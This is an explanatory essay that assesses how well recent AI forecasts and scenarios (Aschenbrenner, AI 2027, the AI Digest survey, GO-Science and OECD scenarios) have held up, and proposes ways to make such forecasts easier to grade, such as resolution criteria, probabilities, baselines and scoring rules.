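Three of Aschenbrenner's predictions were on track: rising ability at office work, growth in "effective compute" and huge investment in data centres. Investment had exceeded his forecast. Effective compute counts gains from both more hardware and better algorithms, and he expected it to grow about tenfold a year. A separate audit in 2025 found this roughly right, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend line, or up to six months ahead or behind.

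The prediction the grader marked wrong was that freely available models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting advantage. Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 were only about three to six months behind the best. A reader objected that the best models were still private and that investors clearly expected them to stay ahead. The grader replied that Aschenbrenner's policy advice, to guard AI models like state secrets, depended on the broader claim. That is a fair reason for grading the broader claim, but a grader who read his words narrowly could reasonably have left the question open.

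Aschenbrenner was also too optimistic about revenue. He expected it to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the highest estimate in March was $60 billion. His central prediction, that AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, still has a year left.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

The best evidence on calibration comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The 421 respondents forecast developments up to the end of 2025, and many also gave a range they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

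| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
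| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across the five tests of ability, about 81 per cent of the ranges contained the result, which is almost perfect calibration. For the two questions about the wider world, 65 per cent did. But everyone was forecasting the same seven outcomes, so one surprise, such as the jump in revenue, made many people's ranges wrong at once.

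Forecasters overestimated the score on only one of the five tests, SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions explain this, because the models it had tested had together solved 87 per cent of the problems. Many respondents also had unusually recent information, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. That raised the top FrontierMath score from 2 to about 24 per cent. The median FrontierMath forecast was well below the eventual result before the announcement and slightly above it afterwards.

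The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and applying the same growth to it would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the error. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, faster than even these enthusiasts expected.

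Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and all three ratings rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50 per cent each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

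People who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. Their accuracy on those scores is therefore weak evidence about which group is right about the 2030s.

### Capability, spending, use and public reaction

Earlier forecasters predicted technology better than they predicted how people would respond to it, and detailed AI scenarios only partly repeat this pattern. Their weakest predictions have been about public reaction. The AI Futures Project called public attention to AI its "biggest predictive error", and the survey's respondents expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. These may be the same mistake, since the project helped produce the analysis and both results come from opinion polls. The authors also suspect that their poll was a poor measure, because AI seems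 much more prominent than a year earlier. But Kokotajlo has separately conceded that AI propaganda had less effect than he feared in his 2021 scenario.

Spending was the easiest part to predict. Computing power grew mostly as *AI 2027* described, and investment exceeded Aschenbrenner's already high forecast. Companies order chips and data centres long in advance, so a forecaster can predict much of the next two years' spending from existing contracts.

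AI use only partly fits the old pattern. Revenue exceeded two forecasts and fell short of one, while personal assistants spread as slowly as *AI 2027* predicted. These results are compatible because a few million programmers and companies paying heavily can produce a lot of revenue without most people changing their habits, so revenue is a poor measure of how many people use AI.

Accuracy varied as much among the capability forecasts as between them and the other groups. Cotra scored ten of her January forecasts in *hurtling through 2026* (2026), five of which she had given an 80 per cent chance and five a 20 per cent chance. By mid-August, AI systems had solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game, and she thought mathematics was well ahead of her predictions. But she knew of no AI that had organised a wedding for 100 guests, and was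 unsure whether one had managed a child's birthday party. The European experts' stories from 2001 were wrong about much the same kind of task, in which software has to deal with many people and businesses to finish one errand.

### How much can such a short record show?

The SWE-bench prediction was made only about three months ahead, and most of the forecasts in the survey about a year ahead. Results over such short periods can't show whether the same people would be accurate over the ten or twenty years that most older exercises covered. The 30 per cent rule for dates is also not much use here, because it would allow an error of only about one month on a three-month forecast.

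Forecasters also graded much of their own work. They had an interest in a good score, although the AI Futures Project published its failures and chose a harsher average than it had to. The State of AI Report, an annual review that is also self-graded, records 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts, most for a year ahead. That is a hit rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half credit for partial hits. Comparing this with a pace of 65 per cent would be meaningless, because the hit rate measures the share of predictions that were correct rather than the speed of progress.

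AI systems helped score several of these forecasts, including Aschenbrenner's. Cotra asked two models whether the birthday party had happened. One answered that it probably had, but unreported, and the other that it probably hadn't. She agreed with the second but recorded the result as unclear. The disagreement shows that AI judges need a resolution criterion as much as human judges do.

Many of the items are also related. Test scores, time horizons and revenue all rise when models improve, so five correct predictions may reflect one correct guess about the speed of progress. Adding more benchmarks to a scorecard therefore provides less evidence than it would if the items were independent.

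The most serious objection, raised by one reader of the gradings, is that being right about the fairly ordinary progress *AI 2027* describes until early 2027 does not establish that the sudden leap it describes next will happen. People who expect such a leap and people who expect slower change make similar predictions until AI can do most research by itself, so nearly everything graded so far fits both views. Lifland thinks careful observers will be able to see evidence that distinguishes the two views before then. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research would be such evidence if other researchers could check it.

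## What should change in the way AI scenarios are written and graded?

People who grade old forecasts have to guess what the writers meant, how sure they were and how hard the question looked at the time. The writers could have recorded all of this with little effort. AI scenarios are recent enough that their writers can still add this information, and the record of older forecasts gives some idea of which additions matter most.

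| Change | Evidence from earlier exercises | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A date and resolution criterion for each claim | Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 forecasts | Strong |
| A stated probability | Readers still dispute how sure Kahn and Wiener were | Strong |
| A baseline recorded at the start | Few studies can separate skill from easy questions | Strong |
| Separate claims for capability and adoption | The Picturephone worked, but hardly anyone bought it | Fairly strong |
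| Independent graders | Kurzweil gave himself 86%; volunteers gave him 30% and 42% | Moderate |
| A fixed grading date | The European stories score 32% for 2010 and 62% for 2026 | Moderate |
| A record of omissions | Funk found eight large technologies missing from one magazine's lists | Strong that omissions matter, weak that recording them helps |

"Strong" here means the change would make a grade more informative. There is much less evidence that it would make the forecasts more accurate, because hardly anyone has compared similar forecasters with and without such rules.

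A baseline matters most when change is rare. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that specialists and other well-educated people made in 1988 and 1997. Some questions asked whether particular countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for only 5 of these 42 questions, so anyone who always predicted "no change" would have been right on 88 per cent of them.

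Forecasters in the same study had to give probabilities in steps of 10 per cent, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. Nobody can now tell which zeros meant "impossible" and which meant "perhaps 3 per cent". People who write about rare disasters should use smaller steps.

### One vague claim, rewritten

Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and civil servants, published five scenarios for 2030 in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In one, Augmented Growth, "around half of businesses have adopted the technology".

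A grader in 2030 would have to decide whether a business counts as using AI if one employee uses a chatbot. That decision could change the answer, because GO-Science reports that about one in four British businesses used AI in 2026, but that fewer than a third of employees in those businesses did. The story also assumes that AI can complete tasks that take a person a month or longer, which is a separate claim.

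The table rewrites both claims. The probabilities are invented.

| | Capability | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A model on sale in Britain completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a working month (167 hours) | At least 45% of British businesses use AI |
| Deadline | 31 December 2029 | 31 December 2029 |
| Evidence | METR's published time horizon | The Office for National Statistics' business survey, with the question it used in 2026 |
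| Baseline | 12 hours in February 2026 | About 25% in 2026 |
| Probability | 90% | 60% |
| Grading | Two people from outside GO-Science, March 2030 | The same two people, March 2030 |

Recording the baseline makes the adoption claim of "around half" look less bold, because the figure falls between two simple projections of the existing trend. Business use of AI had more than doubled since late 2023, rising by roughly five percentage points a year. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach about 43 per cent by the end of 2029. If it kept doubling at the same pace, it would reach about two-thirds.

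The capability trend is less clear. GO-Science gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026, which implies a doubling about every three months, but elsewhere it gives a doubling time of about seven months. The horizon would reach 167 hours in early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one, so forecasters should say which rate they use as the baseline.

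Scenarios should define even familiar terms such as "a month". *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, counts a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends and is more than four times as long as a working month. With a seven-month doubling time, the choice between these definitions moves the forecast date by about 15 months.

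### What the government scenarios already include

GO-Science and the OECD team both describe AI in 2030 and both say that they are not making predictions. They include some of the features a grader would need:

| Feature | GO-Science | OECD paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Mostly 2030, with some events in 2028 or 2029 | 2030 |
| Resolution criteria | No | Partly, through task lengths |
| Probabilities | No | No |
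| Baseline | Current statistics, mostly not linked to claims | Current task lengths and ability scores |
| Capability and adoption | Scored separately | Mostly capability |
| Independent graders | None named | None named |
| Grading date | None | None |
| Record of omissions | None, though an annex compares the old and new scenarios | None |

GO-Science usefully separates capability from adoption, and warns that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption. But it also says the real future will include elements of every scenario, so almost nothing that happens could show the set to be wrong.

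GO-Science's scores would also be hard to use later. It rates each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, but defines the ends of each scale relative to the present, so a 1 for capability still means AI much better than today's. In the Slow Burn scenario, the score for access to AI is 3 in the main text, but in the annex it has risen from 1 to 2.

GO-Science wrote its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 and published it in April 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. The 2026 annex explains how each scenario has changed. For example, "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because AI now seemed unlikely to disappoint conclusively. This is close to a judgment on the old scenario, and GO-Science could go further and grade the whole first set.

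The scenarios leave out likelihoods so that officials will consider every future, but users still have to make their own judgments. When the health department adapted the scenarios, it assumed advanced AI would arrive and used only the three that shared that assumption. That may have been sensible, but a stated probability for each of the two slower futures would have shown how likely the excluded outcomes were thought to be.

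The OECD team interviewed nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 mostly matched its two middle scenarios, "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues". The team concluded that likelihoods were too difficult to assign, but it could still have asked each expert for a probability and published the spread to show readers how uncertain the experts were.

Hobbs and colleagues published numbers, so readers can already check part of their work. They started from GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, which had a 50 per cent time horizon of 137 minutes on software tasks. (One passage gives 217 minutes, probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.) In "Progress Stalls" the horizon levels off at twice the starting length, or about four and a half hours. In "Progress Accelerates" each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, which would bring the horizon to 12 hours towards the end of 2026.

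GO-Science's figure of 12 hours is for February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. On this measure, AI had already passed the ceiling of the slowest scenario and was ahead of the fastest. The measurement is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its range, 5.3 hours, was slightly ahead of the fastest curve. Hobbs and colleagues call their projections illustrative, and software is only one of the seven kinds of task they covered. Their verbal description of "Progress Stalls", with AI doing tasks that take people "hours", could still be judged correct, so readers can see how quickly events overtook the scenario only from the number.

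### A forecast record that people can inspect

The State of AI Report already follows several of these rules. Each year it publishes about ten predictions that name an event, a threshold and a deadline. It grades them in the next edition, with the original wording unchanged and a one-line reason for each verdict.

Of its 69 graded forecasts, 13 were partial hits, and the score is 48 per cent if these count as misses and 67 per cent if they count as hits. The range was widest in the latest round, when the authors marked two of ten forecasts as hits, five as partial and three as misses, so that year's score could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent. The authors advise readers to treat the partials with suspicion, so an outside grader could usefully start with those 13.

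A one-year deadline also fails to distinguish predictions that come true late from those that never do. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The original mark should stand, because the prediction missed its deadline. A second check after three or five years, reported separately, would show how many misses later came true.

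The record lacks probabilities and a baseline. Its authors argue that its hit rate of 48 per cent shouldn't be compared with a coin flip, because most of their forecasts concerned unusual events. They are probably right, but nobody recorded how unusual the events seemed beforehand, so the hit rate could be impressive or ordinary. Readers can now vote on the nine open forecasts for 2027, and their votes could supply a baseline if the authors save an early count, before the outcomes start to become clear.

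### Would precision make scenarios dull or timid?

Writers who have to attach a date and a data source to everything may avoid the strange possibilities that are often the reason for writing a scenario. In his article for the IFTF, Jamais Cascio argues that even wildly optimistic scenarios can help people notice early signs of positive change. Muehlhauser also notes that turning a vague expectation into a precise forecast can take substantial skill and effort.

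But writers can tell the story freely and then add perhaps a dozen claims on which it depends, instead of attaching a criterion to every sentence. GO-Science already asks officials to work out what they would need to measure to tell which future is approaching. The scenario writers are better placed to do this, and early signs are easier to notice if they have been listed. There seems to be no study of whether such a list makes the stories less imaginative, so this part of the objection remains open.

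Scoring forecasts by hit rate can reward safe claims. The State of AI Report says that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". Scoring each forecast by how much it improves on a baseline helps, because repeating a safe baseline then earns nothing. Suppose an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening, the baseline gives it 5 per cent, and a forecaster correctly says 20. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.16 and the baseline's is 0.1825 (lower is better), so the forecaster earns credit on average, even though the event will probably not happen. A single result is mostly luck, so this works only over many forecasts.

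For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, which is −ln(p) if an event with stated probability p happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1 per cent chance, another gives it 0.01 per cent, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a much stronger reason to take small risks seriously.

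### Vivid stories and the conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that there would be both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second group gave higher estimates on average, even though any year with both events is also a year with a break in relations.

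In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which cannot exceed P(A). The invasion makes the story feel more convincing because it supplies a cause, but it is also another event that has to happen.

AI scenarios carry the same risk. For its first set, GO-Science took two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts chose the five they found most diverse and informative rather than the most likely. If all 32 had been equally likely, there would have been a 16 per cent chance that one of the five came true.

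Writers can reduce the problem by giving a probability for the broad outcome before they write the story, and then a probability for that outcome happening with all the story's details. If the second probability is higher than the first, at least one of them is wrong. Even with this check, readers may remember the story and forget the probabilities.

People can also underestimate an outcome that could happen in many ways or at many times. If an event has an independent 10 per cent chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who gave an event at least a 10 per cent chance within five years raised their estimates for later dates by less than this formula implies. People may therefore overestimate the chance of a single dramatic path to an AI disaster and underestimate the total risk from all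 the less dramatic paths.

### Warnings that people heed

Graders need a way to handle warnings that worked, like those about the ozone layer. GO-Science deals with part of this problem by writing scenarios about what could happen if the British government adopts no new policy in response.

A conditional claim should name the action that would cancel it. A made-up example is "unemployment will exceed 8 per cent by 2030 unless Parliament passes a wage subsidy for workers whom AI displaces". If Parliament passes the subsidy, the grader marks the claim void, neither true nor false. Without a named action, the forecaster could claim that the warning had prevented any predicted disaster that didn't happen.

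Graders can mark most of GO-Science's capability claims normally despite this excuse, because American and Chinese companies develop nearly all of the most advanced AI, and British policy is unlikely to change what it can do by 2030. Claims about British jobs are harder to grade, because if ministers respond to a warning with several small measures, nobody can say with confidence what would have happened otherwise.

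### Do lessons from 20-year forecasts apply to AI?

The best evidence that people can forecast 25 years ahead comes from subjects that change slowly. Tetlock and colleagues chose questions where change was uncommon but possible. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the other forecasters, and also beat a baseline that used the true frequency of change. On whether countries' borders would change, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. Accuracy also fell about two and a half times as fast as the horizon lengthened.

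The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. The results disprove the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but they don't support long-range forecasts of fast-moving technology.

AI capability changes very quickly. If time horizons double every three to seven months, a four-year forecast covers roughly 7 to 16 doublings. By comparison, a 20-year forecast about computers whose cost halves every two years covers 10 halvings. A 2026 forecast about AI in 2030 may therefore span as much technical change as a 1980 forecast about computers in 2000.

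The older lessons should apply better to adoption, because companies still have to train staff and regulators still have to approve products. Some questions that matter for AI, such as which countries can make the most advanced chips, also have answers that change slowly enough to resemble those in Tetlock's study. A scenario could reasonably cover 15 years for those questions and only two or three for what models can do.

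*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who are well calibrated on precise, short-term questions may not be on vague, long-term ones. It also finds no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers or practised forecasters deserve more weight. Scenario teams could ask both groups and publish each group's answers separately, along with an average. In Tetlock's study, averaging many people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, the longest horizon tested.
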